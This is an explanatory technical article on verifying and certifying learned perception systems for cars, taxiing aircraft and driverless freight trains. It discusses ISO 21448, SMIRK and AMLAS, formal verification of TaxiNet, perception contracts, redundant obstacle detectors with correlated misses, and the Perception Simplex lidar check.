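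None of these documents sets a universal pass mark for a pedestrian detector. Under ISO 21448, developers choose a principle for acceptable risk, such as requiring the automated function to be no more dangerous than a competent driver, and then turn it into a target for testing. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives one undesired event per million kilometres as an example. By the 3/n rule, supporting that target at 95% confidence takes 3 million kilometres without such an event.

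### Harm from a component rated as harmless

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm warn that developers may exempt a learned component from safety analysis by rating it under the wrong standard. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a person could prevent the harm. If the combined rating is low enough, the component gets the label QM (quality management), which means ordinary good engineering is sufficient.

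Their example is a car that offers hands-off driving on motorways. The perception software mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway and offers the feature. The driver accepts and takes his hands off the wheel, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. The analysis rates the possible injuries as severe but the situation as rare and normally controllable, so the component gets the QM label. ISO 21448 still requires the developer to assess the remaining risk if the error could injure someone and isn't generally controllable, however rare the situation is.

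The argument is sound and exposes a circularity. The rating depends on the driver noticing that the road is unsuitable, while the feature indicates that it is suitable. The argument is limited as evidence of actual danger because the scenario is hypothetical. The paper reports no crash or measured error rate and assumes that the remaining risk would exceed the acceptable level.

Some of the requirements that Abbaspour and colleagues then derive show how easy it is to set such numbers badly. The software must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time and make no more than one mistake in ten hours. If it classifies the road five times a second, it does so 180,000 times in ten hours, and the 99% requirement would allow 1,800 mistakes instead of one. Abbaspour and colleagues present the list as a proof of concept, but a supplier who met only the 99% requirement could deliver software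 that is far from safe.

In SMIRK's hazard analysis, the rating of a missed pedestrian as highly controllable also assumes that the driver can respond. This assumption is better justified here than in the hands-off example, because drivers using SMIRK are still expected to steer and watch the road. It would need to be reassessed if a carmaker combined SMIRK with a feature that let drivers stop doing either.

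### From accuracy to safety

Measured accuracy can support a safety claim, but only with an argument about how the errors are distributed. Suppose a detector misses 7% of images. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the same pedestrian five times in a row would be

0.07⁵ ≈ 0.0000017

or about one in 600,000. If the misses were concentrated on certain people, the detector could miss 7% of pedestrians every time and still have the same score. SMIRK's requirement for sequences of five images addresses this, which makes the change from 1% to 3% more than a clerical matter.

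The verification set has more than 200,000 images but only three different human figures, and the guard performed poorly on one of them. A fourth figure, such as someone with an umbrella or a pushchair, could produce a result that can't be predicted from those images. The team didn't use formal proof because it judged the method too immature for a network as complex as YOLOv5.

Paterson and colleagues advise engineers to choose difficult verification data, including combinations known to trouble human drivers. SMIRK's team instead put every figure through the same regular grid of distances, speeds and angles, which covers the narrow domain evenly but isn't a determined attempt to make the detector fail. Paterson and colleagues still count SMIRK among the independent studies that support AMLAS, and it does support the claim that another team can follow all six stages. Nobody tested whether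 following them makes a vehicle safer. Paterson and colleagues also accept that AMLAS needs to be combined with an analysis of the whole vehicle, because a safe component isn't enough to make the vehicle safe.

### Who checks the case, and what retraining undoes

Reviewers from SMIRK's partner organisations formally inspected the requirements and data documents, first reading them separately and then comparing findings. Different companies developed and tested the model. But all of them belonged to the same project, and the paper's first three authors decided that the final requirement tests had passed. The partners were also reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply legal liability, so the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the work.

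None of these checks caught the relaxed limit or the missing pairs of test values. AMLAS lists the evidence that should exist, so reviewers can easily spot a missing document. It helps less when a document exists but doesn't support the claim.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose that a government body or an accredited third party check each safety case and that a public registry keep the approved versions. An assessor with no stake in the result would be more likely to recalculate the tables, but the work would be expensive. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, note that safety cases for autonomous systems already take a lot of resources to create and are hard to maintain.

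Maintenance is a particular problem for learned components. Lee and colleagues point out that a traditional safety case assumes the approved configuration will stay fixed, while a supplier may update an AI model outside the system owner's control. They write mainly about generative AI. SMIRK avoids the problem because its team trained and froze its own network, but a carmaker that buys its detector from a supplier would need to know about every new version before it reached the road.

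If the SMIRK team added the road worker to the training images to fix its guard, it could keep the hazard analysis and operational design domain. It would have to retrain the autoencoder and probably the detector, choose new thresholds for both, and repeat the internal tests, verification and simulator scenarios. It would then have to revise every argument based on the old results. ISO/PAS 8800 requires new approval before a modified system returns to use, and AMLAS repeats its deployment stage for every update. Even moving the same model to different hardware can require new tests, because a smaller computer may store the model's parameters less precisely.

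The team would also need new pedestrian figures. Once it has used the road worker's results to improve the system, testing on that figure again would no longer be an independent check of the improvement. The other seven figures can't replace it because the team has already used each of them for training or testing.

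## TaxiNet: what can be proved about a network that reads camera images

SMIRK's team judged formal proof too immature for its pedestrian detector. Several research groups have attempted such proofs for an easier task, steering an aircraft along a taxiway. Boeing's experimental system for this task uses a neural network called TaxiNet. It takes a camera image and outputs the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its heading error, which is the angle between its direction and the centreline.

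*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes TaxiNet as a 24-layer network that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. On 11,108 images from Boeing, its estimates were wrong by an average of 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. To count as safe, the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and 35 degrees of its direction.

### Camera, network, controller, aircraft

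TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position from a camera image, and a controller turns the estimate into a steering command. The aircraft's movement then changes the next image, so engineers call this a closed loop.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the steering rule for a smaller network that does the same job on a simulated Cessna:

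steering angle = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the distance to the right of the centreline in metres, and θ is the heading error in degrees. If the aircraft is 2 metres to the right and points 5 degrees to the right, the rule sets the steering angle to 3.7 degrees left. At the Cessna's taxiing speed of 5 metres per second, this turns the aircraft back by about 3.7 degrees each second.

If the network wrongly puts the aircraft 2 metres to the left, the rule steers the aircraft only 0.7 degrees to the left. One such mistake does little harm, because the network makes a new estimate from the next picture. If it made the same mistake in every picture, the aircraft would drift off the 20-metre-wide runway in about half a minute.

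Much of the work on verifying image networks concerns local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given image can't change the output much. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) points out that proving this property doesn't show whether the closed loop is safe.

### A proof with intervals

Testing shows what a network does on the inputs somebody tried. Formal verification computes a guarantee for every input in a set, including those nobody tried. A network with two inputs is small enough to verify by hand:

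h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The network reports an obstacle if y exceeds 0.2. Each max is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose a sensor measures x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, and there really is an obstacle. The calculation follows the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

| | Each input uncertain by 0.1 | Each input uncertain by 0.2 |
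|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| x₂ | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| x₂ − 0.5 | −0.3 to −0.1 | −0.4 to 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

With an uncertainty of 0.1, y is always at least 0.3, so the network detects the obstacle for every possible pair of inputs. With an uncertainty of 0.2, y can fall to 0.1 and the property fails. The network really does miss the obstacle when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.5.

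Intervals can also raise a false alarm about the network itself. If the output changes to h₁ + h₂, the threshold to 0.1 and the measured x₂ to 0.6, with an uncertainty of 0.1, then h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4 and h₂ between 0 and 0.2. The intervals therefore allow an output of 0, which is below the threshold. But h₁ is smallest when x₂ is large, and h₂ is smallest when x₂ is small, so they can't both be 0 unless x₁ falls below its range. The true minimum output is 0.2, which is above the threshold.

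### From 300 units to 100,000

An exact solver avoids such false alarms by splitting the problem into cases. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning zero. Once the solver has fixed the state of every unit, the network reduces to a linear formula with an exact minimum that is easy to find. In the last example, both units are on throughout the range, so the output is

(x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − 0.5) = x₁ − 0.5

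and x₂ cancels. Two ReLUs have at most four combinations of states, but 300 have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex, which researchers at Stanford University published in 2017, made networks of that size manageable. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. The researchers tried it on 45 experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and together they were meant to replace a very large table of advice. Five inputs described the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and the outputs scored five pieces of advice, such as a hard left turn or no turn.

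Engineers could write a property for these networks as a list of ranges. For example, if the other aircraft is near, straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that the way is clear. Reluplex proved some properties and found inputs that violated others, though some calculations took hours.

Later tools include Marabou, an exact solver from 2019, and the CROWN family, which replaces each ReLU with one straight line above it and another below. The bounds can be wider than the true range but never narrower. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) used CROWN on steering networks with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. Each check took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

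The largest of these networks has about 340 times as many units as an ACAS Xu network, but this comparison makes the newer tools look more capable than they are. Ghalan and colleagues varied only one number per picture, whereas an ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and they calculated bounds instead of exact answers. They also kept their networks small on purpose, because larger networks require more computation.

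### No formula for a taxiway

The main obstacle, which faster solvers don't remove, is defining the images to check. To prove that TaxiNet works on every picture of a taxiway, an engineer has to specify mathematically which pictures those are. A distance can be specified as a range of numbers, such as 500 to 1,000 metres, but nobody has a formula for what a taxiway looks like. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) finds no established method for mathematically describing the images a system might encounter in the real world.

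Proving the property for all possible images would be hopeless. Katz and colleagues' network takes greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels, but with 256 shades per pixel there are about 10³⁰⁸ of them, and nearly all are noise for which no output is correct.

A solver can handle the set of pictures made by letting each pixel of a real picture change slightly, but that set leaves out the same scene at night, because nightfall changes most pixels a lot. Ghalan and colleagues note that a set wide enough to include the night picture also includes pictures that no camera could produce, so a failure in that set may occur only on a picture the network would never receive.

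Researchers have responded by replacing the camera with a model, summarising the network's measured errors, or working out how much error the controller can tolerate.

### A second network in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues trained a generator, a network that produces pictures, on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. The generator takes the aircraft's offset and heading, plus two numbers that account for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. They then joined the generator to the network under test. The combined network takes these four numbers and returns an estimate of the aircraft's position, so a solver doesn't have to handle a set of pictures.

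The researchers divided the possible offsets and headings into 128 bins each, giving 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool calculated the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated picture could cause. They then used a simple model of the aircraft's motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next. By repeating this step, they found all the places the aircraft could end up.

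The method proves that, in closed loop, an aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. For starting positions near the edge with the nose pointing outwards, the method can't rule out that the aircraft leaves the runway. It probably would, because there is little time to turn.

The guarantee assumes that the generator can produce every picture the real camera takes. To check this, Katz and colleagues searched for the generated picture closest to each training image. Most were close, and the worst differed by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. But the proof doesn't cover a real picture that is only close to a generated one. The check also used the training images, which all came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, so it provides little evidence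 about rain, dusk or another airport.

The researchers also had to adjust the set, because in early results the generator often drew odd artefacts when its two extra inputs were near their limits. They restricted those inputs to 80% of the range. This was sensible, since a failure on a malformed picture would have been a false alarm, but it means that the researchers decided which pictures counted after seeing some results.

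### Counting the network's mistakes

Păsăreanu and colleagues don't describe the pictures at all. They divided the aircraft's heading into three classes and counted how often TaxiNet put each of the 11,108 images into the right one:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

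A similar table covers the offset, with five classes. These percentages replace the camera and the network in a model of the loop. A program called a probabilistic model checker then adds up the probabilities of all paths that lead off the taxiway or past 35 degrees.

One such path shows how it works. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. TaxiNet gets the offset right (84.2%) but estimates that the aircraft points left (30.4%), so the controller turns right. The model now places the aircraft right of centre and pointing right. If TaxiNet next puts it on the centreline (33.9%) and pointing left (10.7%), the controller turns right again, and the heading error passes 35 degrees. The chance of this path is

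0.842 × 0.304 × 0.339 × 0.107 ≈ 0.009

or almost 1% in two steps. No pilot would accept that, but the model's classes are so coarse that a single turn moves the aircraft from one to the next. The figures are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accidents.

Păsăreanu and colleagues compared the system with and without a runtime monitor, which checks the activity of units in TaxiNet's last layers for patterns that tend to accompany errors. If the monitor rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The monitor accepted 82.1% of the images. Among those, TaxiNet misclassified right as left in 4.8% of cases, compared with 10.7% without the monitor. The calculated risk for the whole system was also lower with the monitor.

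The calculated chance of aborting is about 0.179¹⁰, or 3 in 100 million, for any ten images. This is probably too low, because the calculation again treats successive images as independent.

The method also assumes that the images are, and will remain, a fair sample of what the camera records. The entries in the table are only estimates, even where the network made no mistakes. TaxiNet never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to include this uncertainty throughout the calculation, but the program could not get beyond four steps in two hours. They also left out every type of mistake that had not occurred in their data.

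A change in lighting can violate the assumption. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided Boeing's images into bright and dark. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The researchers then calculated the aircraft's risk of straying too far from the centreline over two stretches of 20 steps each. They assumed that it had at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight, and otherwise had the worst possible start.

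| Light during the two stretches | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times the figure for a bright day and little more than half the figure for the dark. An operator who knew the separate figures could restrict the system to good light, which would be a better use of the analysis than averaging them.

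Watson and colleagues also deal with light that changes in an unknown order. Suppose that any stretch, bright or dark, has an error probability of at most ε, and leaves an aircraft that hasn't failed in a position good enough for the same bound to apply to the next. The probability of an error in k stretches is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

With ε at 3%, ten stretches give a bound of 26%. Somebody still has to list the conditions in advance and collect images for each. The calculation leaves out any condition not on the list, such as a wet taxiway at sunset.

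### How wrong may the estimate be?

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, started from the requirement that the car stay in its lane, which they could specify without having to specify what a lane looks like. They then worked backwards through the controller to find how much error in the position estimate it could tolerate. Later papers call the result a perception contract. For every true position, it lists the estimates that keep the vehicle safe.

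Suppose a car is half a metre left of the lane's centre. If the controller steers back towards the centre whenever the estimate is between 0.1 and 1.2 metres left, the contract allows any estimate in that range. An estimate of 0.3 metres left is wrong but harmless, while an estimate of 0.2 metres right breaks the contract because the controller might steer the car further left.

Hsieh and colleagues built such contracts for a simulated electric car that uses the lane-detection network LaneNet. They divided the car's possible positions into regions and fitted a straight-line formula to the network's typical error in each. They then used an optimisation program to find the smallest further deviation that could break the safety condition, and set the limit just below it. A program-analysis tool checked the controller's C code and a model of the car's motion to confirm that the car stays in its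 lane whenever the contract holds.

This partly answers the question of what a learned component's specification should be. The contract is readable and comes from what the vehicle needs, so a tester can check the network against it without defining a lane in pixels.

The analysis doesn't prove that the network keeps to the contract. Hsieh and colleagues measured how often it does on simulated images. In the better conditions, more than 90% of the estimates were within the limits, but in some regions the estimates matched the contract poorly. They warn against reading the percentage as the probability that the car is safe, since nobody knows how closely the test conditions match real roads. An estimate outside the contract also doesn't always cause a crash, and Watson and colleagues point out that contracts don't provide a risk figure for that case.

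### Acting on the worst plausible position

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, September 2026) uses contracts to correct a network's position estimates while the car is driving. A contract specifies which estimates are allowed for each true position, but the true position is unknown during a drive. The software therefore uses the contract in reverse. Given an estimate, it lists the true positions that could have produced it and passes the most dangerous one to the controller.

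For example, the camera software might estimate that the car ahead is 20 metres away. If the true distance in fog could be anywhere from 14 to 25 metres when the software gives that estimate, the controller acts as if the gap were 14 metres. Another neural network supplies the possible true distances. Miao and colleagues trained it on about 5,000 pairs of true positions and estimates from a driving simulator.

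They tested a car following another on three roads, in six kinds of weather, with three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54 combinations. With two learned detectors, one for vehicles and one for lanes, it crashed or left its lane in all 45 combinations with bad weather. The correction prevented these failures in 33 of the 45, and those drives took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

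Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe, provided the true position is always on the list. On test data, the list included it 91.2% of the time, so the proof's condition did not hold. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to this.

The correction's success also depended heavily on the controller. It rescued all 15 bad-weather drives with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third, although all three used the same detectors. Some controllers may steer the car into positions where the list is wrong more often. A developer could not assume that a correction tested with one controller would work with another.

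### Between the tested conditions

A car that passes in clear weather and in thick fog might still fail in thin fog. Ghalan and colleagues looked for such gaps in networks that take a camera image and output a steering angle directly. They recorded pairs of simulated images from the same spot, one clear and one in fog, at night or under a low sun, and blended them:

blend = clear + s × (disturbed − clear)

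The variable s sets the strength of the disturbance in the picture, from none at 0 to full at 1. CROWN calculated how far the steering could move for any s in between.

To decide how much movement was too much, the researchers calculated how far a constant steering error δ carries the car sideways in T seconds:

sideways drift = v²T²δ / (2L)

The speed v was 20 mph, the wheelbase L was 3 metres, and the car had 67 centimetres to spare on each side. T was 1.85 seconds, a value fitted to the lane departures on the first of two roads. These values give a limit of about 0.84 degrees. The method certified the network if the average steering deviation over a whole lap stayed below this limit for every strength.

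The table compares the calculation with test drives at full strength. (Here "certified" is a mathematical label, not a regulator's approval.)

| Road and training images | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Certified, stayed in lane | Refused, left lane | Refused, left lane |
| Highway, all conditions | Certified, stayed in lane | Certified, stayed in lane | Certified, stayed in lane |
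| City road, clear only | Refused, left lane | Refused, left lane | Refused, left lane |
| City road, all conditions | Refused, stayed in lane | Refused, stayed in lane | Certified, stayed in lane |

The calculation agrees with the drive in 10 of 12 cases. In the other two, it rejects networks that drove well, because it allows the fog or darkness to change independently at each of 133 points along the road. The simulator can't produce this, but patchy fog and street lamps can produce something similar, so the calculation isn't necessarily too strict.

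The network trained only on clear images of the city road deviated most at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun. Its average deviation peaked at 101% of the limit in fog and 187% under low sun, compared with 69% and 37% at full strength. Checking only clear and full-strength conditions would have certified the network in both cases, even though it exceeded the limit between them.

Ghalan and colleagues say that these intermediate values explain why the car left its lane on every lap. But the laps took place at full strength, where the calculated deviation was within the limit, so a weakness at half strength can't be the reason. The lap average is a more likely explanation. If a disturbance pushed the car left on one bend and equally far right on another, the two deviations would cancel in the average even though the car went out of its lane both times. The proof is sound for the average,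 but inferring from the average that the car stays in its lane depends on a fitted number and a dozen comparisons.

Nobody has yet driven in the intermediate conditions, and Ghalan and colleagues leave that to future work. Blending a clear picture with a night picture also doesn't necessarily produce a picture of dusk. The method is an easy way to find conditions worth testing, which may be its best use for now.

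### European aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first usable guidance on machine learning in 2021. Păsăreanu and colleagues present their analysis as a step towards filling a gap in that guidance, the quantitative assessment of risk. The 2021 edition covers software that assists a person, and a second edition, from 2024, adds software that works with a person as a team. Neither edition covers systems that act with little or no human supervision, such as an aircraft that taxis with nobody watching.

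Both editions are non-binding concept papers that developers can use to prepare for certification. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation.

The guidance centers on learning assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in the way a model learns from data. Developers must define the operational design domain, show that the data cover it, and provide evidence that the trained model works on new data and tolerates disturbances. They must then check that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. Formal methods can supply some of this evidence, but the guidance doesn't require a proof that the network is correct on every image.

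Like the FAA, EASA treats frozen and adaptive models separately, and its 2021 and 2024 guidance covers only frozen ones. A developer could apply it to a frozen version of TaxiNet that assists a pilot, but not to one that keeps learning as the aircraft taxis.

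## Driverless freight trains: checking a learned detector with an independent one

A research project led by Airbus was also meant to study aircraft taxiing, but its researchers lacked the data and worked on freight trains instead. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) argue that authorities could already certify a freight train with nobody on board to run on ordinary European tracks at up to 120 km/h. They found no reliable failure rates for camera-based obstacle detection above that speed.

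Driverless metros have run for decades, but on tracks that people can't easily enter. On an open railway, a person, a fallen tree or a car on a level crossing may block the track. In 2023, Peleska and colleagues knew of prototypes for open railways, but none was fully certified to run without staff. They analyse a design rather than a built train, and call their analysis a thought experiment.

### Where the design allows learning

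A train can't steer, and the signalling system already keeps other trains off its route. The perception module therefore only has to find unexpected objects, estimate their distance and work out whether they are on this track or the next one. If an obstacle is far away, a hand-written central program slows the train with its normal brakes in case the obstacle moves, and stops the train if it doesn't. If the obstacle is too close for the normal brakes, the program applies the emergency brakes.

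This simplicity lets the designers use learning only for perception. Engineers can verify the central program, the radio and the brake controls under the existing European railway standards, EN 50128 and EN 50129. Those standards have no rules for software trained on data, so engineers must also apply UL 4600 to the obstacle detector. If the train had to read trackside signs, its sign reader would need UL 4600 too. The network is fixed after training. Peleska and colleagues consider trains that keep adapting their own plans the least likely to become certifiable.

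In this design, if the obstacle detector fails, the train stops until a remote operator takes over or a driver comes on board. A driver also notices odd noises and overheating parts, and Peleska and colleagues could not say how to specify a machine that would do the same. They leave the module for this task out of the rest of their analysis, so their case is stronger for the obstacle detector than for the whole train.

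The detector's target is at most one dangerous miss in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). Peleska and colleagues justify this target by the small number of people a freight train endangers, and they keep a driver on trains carrying dangerous goods. No railway standard had set such a target for driverless trains, but Peleska and colleagues expected the official one to be no stricter. For comparison, *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) lists 10⁻⁷ failures per hour for the second-strictest level of the car standard ISO 26262 and 10⁻⁸ for the strictest.

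### Drawing obstacles until nothing new turns up

Testers could estimate how often the network misses obstacles by showing it random pictures of them and counting the misses, but this takes enormous samples when misses are rare. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) cites an estimate that measuring a miss rate of 10⁻¹² would take about 10¹³ pictures.

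They propose sorting the pictures first. A mathematical analysis of the trained network divides the possible pictures into classes, so that the network treats all pictures in a class alike. Testers then draw random obstacle pictures from a large database until every known class has come up at least once. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after collectors who need one of each card in a series. With six equally common classes, like the faces of a die, the average number of draws is

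6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) = 14.7

and rare classes make it much larger.

Suppose there is one more, undiscovered class in which the network misses every obstacle. If testers draw 3,000 pictures and find no new class, they can claim with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule, that any such class accounts for at most one in 1,000 obstacles. They add this figure to the miss rate they measured.

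Proving tiny probabilities therefore still takes a lot of testing, even with sorting. Sorting does let testers check whether their pictures cover every kind of behaviour the analysis found in the network. The method also needs independent draws from a database that resembles the real railway. If the database contains no fallen wardrobes, drawing more pictures won't reveal that the network misses them.

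### Six detectors that each miss 4%

Each detection module has two cameras with separate computers and power supplies. A neural network processes images from one camera, and hand-engineered algorithms process images from the other. A voting program reports an obstacle if either channel detects one, passes on the shorter distance estimate, and signals a fault if the channels disagree for long. The risk calculation for this design uses assumed miss rates.

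Peleska and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, since published results suggested that no existing one missed fewer than 2%. If the misses are independent, both channels miss 0.04² = 0.0016 of obstacles. With an obstacle or badly degraded pictures twice a day, one module fails at a rate of

(2/24) × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

This is more than 1,000 times the target. The design therefore uses three modules, and the train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear:

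(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

On paper, six mediocre detectors now have a combined failure rate about 300 times lower than the target, but this result depends almost entirely on the assumption that they fail independently. Suppose that all six miss the same one obstacle in 1,000, perhaps a grey rock on grey ballast at dusk. The failure rate is then at least (2/24) × 0.001, or 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 800 times the target, however well they detect everything else.

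To meet the target, the three modules may jointly miss at most one obstacle in about 830,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this directly would take 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss, and a train that meets two obstacles a day would need more than 3,400 years to encounter that many.

Gleirscher and colleagues point out that EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, such as a broken circuit, and not against flaws in design or training. They turn to UL 4600 because it lets developers include imperfect learning in the failure calculation. Developers still have to show that the learned detector's misses are independent of the other detectors' misses.

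### When misses coincide

Take two detectors that each miss one obstacle in 1,000, so p = 0.001. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the detectors always miss the same obstacles. The probability that both miss is

p² + ρ p(1 − p)

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
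| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 10.1% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.1 between the two detectors' misses makes the pair miss about 100 times as often as it would if the misses were independent. The second detector is still worth having because it cuts misses by a factor of ten, although the reduction would be a factor of 1,000 with independent misses.

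Two detectors can have correlated misses without sharing any parts. Suppose one obstacle in 100 is hard to detect, and each detector misses 10% of the hard ones and none of the others. Each then misses one obstacle in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses on the hard obstacles are independent, both detectors miss the same obstacle in 1% of the hard cases, or one in 10,000 overall. The correlation between their misses is then about 0.1.

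To reduce the correlation, engineers have to choose detectors that struggle with different obstacles. Peleska and colleagues suggest two networks with different structures and training data, a network beside hand-engineered image processing, or a camera beside a radar. Different training data helps only if the second set contains what the first one lacked. A different algorithm may help little when the picture is too dark. A radar doesn't need daylight, so pairing it with a camera probably reduces shared misses more than either of the other options. But Peleska and colleagues go too far when they treat a camera and a radar as independent from the outset, because an obstacle behind a bend is hidden from both.

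They also propose a way to measure independence. A program marks the pixels that led each channel to its answer, and a chi-squared test, a standard statistical check for association, compares the two sets. One channel might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. Comparing pixels is sensible, but it is an odd substitute for counting misses. If a car is on the left of the picture, two good detectors should both use pixels there, so their pixels should be related. Detectors that rely on different parts of the car can also both fail when snow covers it.

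Running both detectors on the same obstacles gives a more direct answer. In 100,000 obstacles, each detector in the example misses about 100. Testers should expect 0.1 joint misses if the misses are independent and about ten if their correlation is 0.1, so a test of manageable size can reveal a serious correlation. Ruling one out is harder, because even if the second detector finds all 100 obstacles that the first one missed, its miss rate on such obstacles could still be as high as 3% by the 3/n rule. The joint miss rate could then be 3 in 100,000, or 30 times the rate expected if the misses were independent.

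### A geometric check for road vehicles

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) pairs a learned detector with a much simpler, hand-engineered lidar program. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, drives the car. The lidar program runs alongside it and applies the brakes if Apollo's detector has missed an obstacle that the car might hit.

The lidar program doesn't classify anything. To avoid a collision, it only needs the distance to the obstacle and the line on the road that the car must not cross. The program, called Depth Clustering, works through each vertical column of laser points from the bottom up and calculates the slope between neighbours:

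slope = arctan(difference in height / difference in horizontal distance)

The program marks an obstacle when the slope from one point to the next changes by more than 10 degrees. On a road, the next point may be 1 metre further away and 2 centimetres higher, a slope of 1.1 degrees. On the back of a car, it may be 5 centimetres further away and 30 centimetres higher, a slope of 80.5 degrees.

Because the rule is simple, Bansal and colleagues could calculate from the lidar's height and beam angles which obstacles must trigger it. For the roof lidar on Waymo's test cars, under stated conditions, these include every obstacle within 75 metres that is at least half a metre tall and wide enough for a laser reading to land on it. The readings are 0.136 degrees apart, so an obstacle 75 metres away must be about 18 centimetres wide. Bansal and colleagues note that nobody had managed such an analysis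 for a perception system based on deep learning.

### How fast the car may go

A guaranteed detection distance D gives a safe speed. If the software takes L seconds to respond and the car then brakes at a, it stops within

D = vL + v²/(2a)

and solving for the speed gives

v = √(a²L² + 2aD) − aL

For their simulated car, Bansal and colleagues assume an obstacle 75 centimetres tall, braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds. The car's maximum speed is then 17.71 metres per second, about 64 km/h. This speed corresponds to a D of only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres. The gaps between the lidar's 32 beams widen with distance, so beyond D there is no guarantee that enough of them will hit the obstacle.

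The delay of 0.01 seconds is optimistic. Bansal and colleagues' own worst-case measurements for the lidar program and the braking decision add up to 0.048 seconds, and a real car also needs time to complete a scan and build up brake pressure. The limit falls to about 55 km/h with a delay of 0.37 seconds, which is how long TUM's racing car took from lidar reading to brakes. It falls to about 42 km/h if the road is also wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s².

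Even below the limit, the guarantee covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away. The car can still hit a cyclist who rides out ten metres ahead. The obstacle must also reflect laser light back to the lidar, which some glass, mirror-like surfaces and very absorbent materials don't do. The lidar can also miss low debris and thin sheets seen edge-on. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In dense fog the simulated lidar would reach 1 metre, but its lowest beam normally meets the road 3.9 metres away. The program needs at least one point on the road in front of an obstacle, so the guarantee no longer holds, and something else has to recognise the fog and stop the car.

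### Recordings and simulated collisions

Bansal and colleagues tested the lidar program on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public recordings. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles close enough to pose a risk, counting each obstacle once per frame. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses, which the researchers inspected by hand. They blamed 153 on label boxes that were too large or in the wrong place, and in the other ten the program had split a vehicle into two boxes, so they concluded that it had missed no obstacles.

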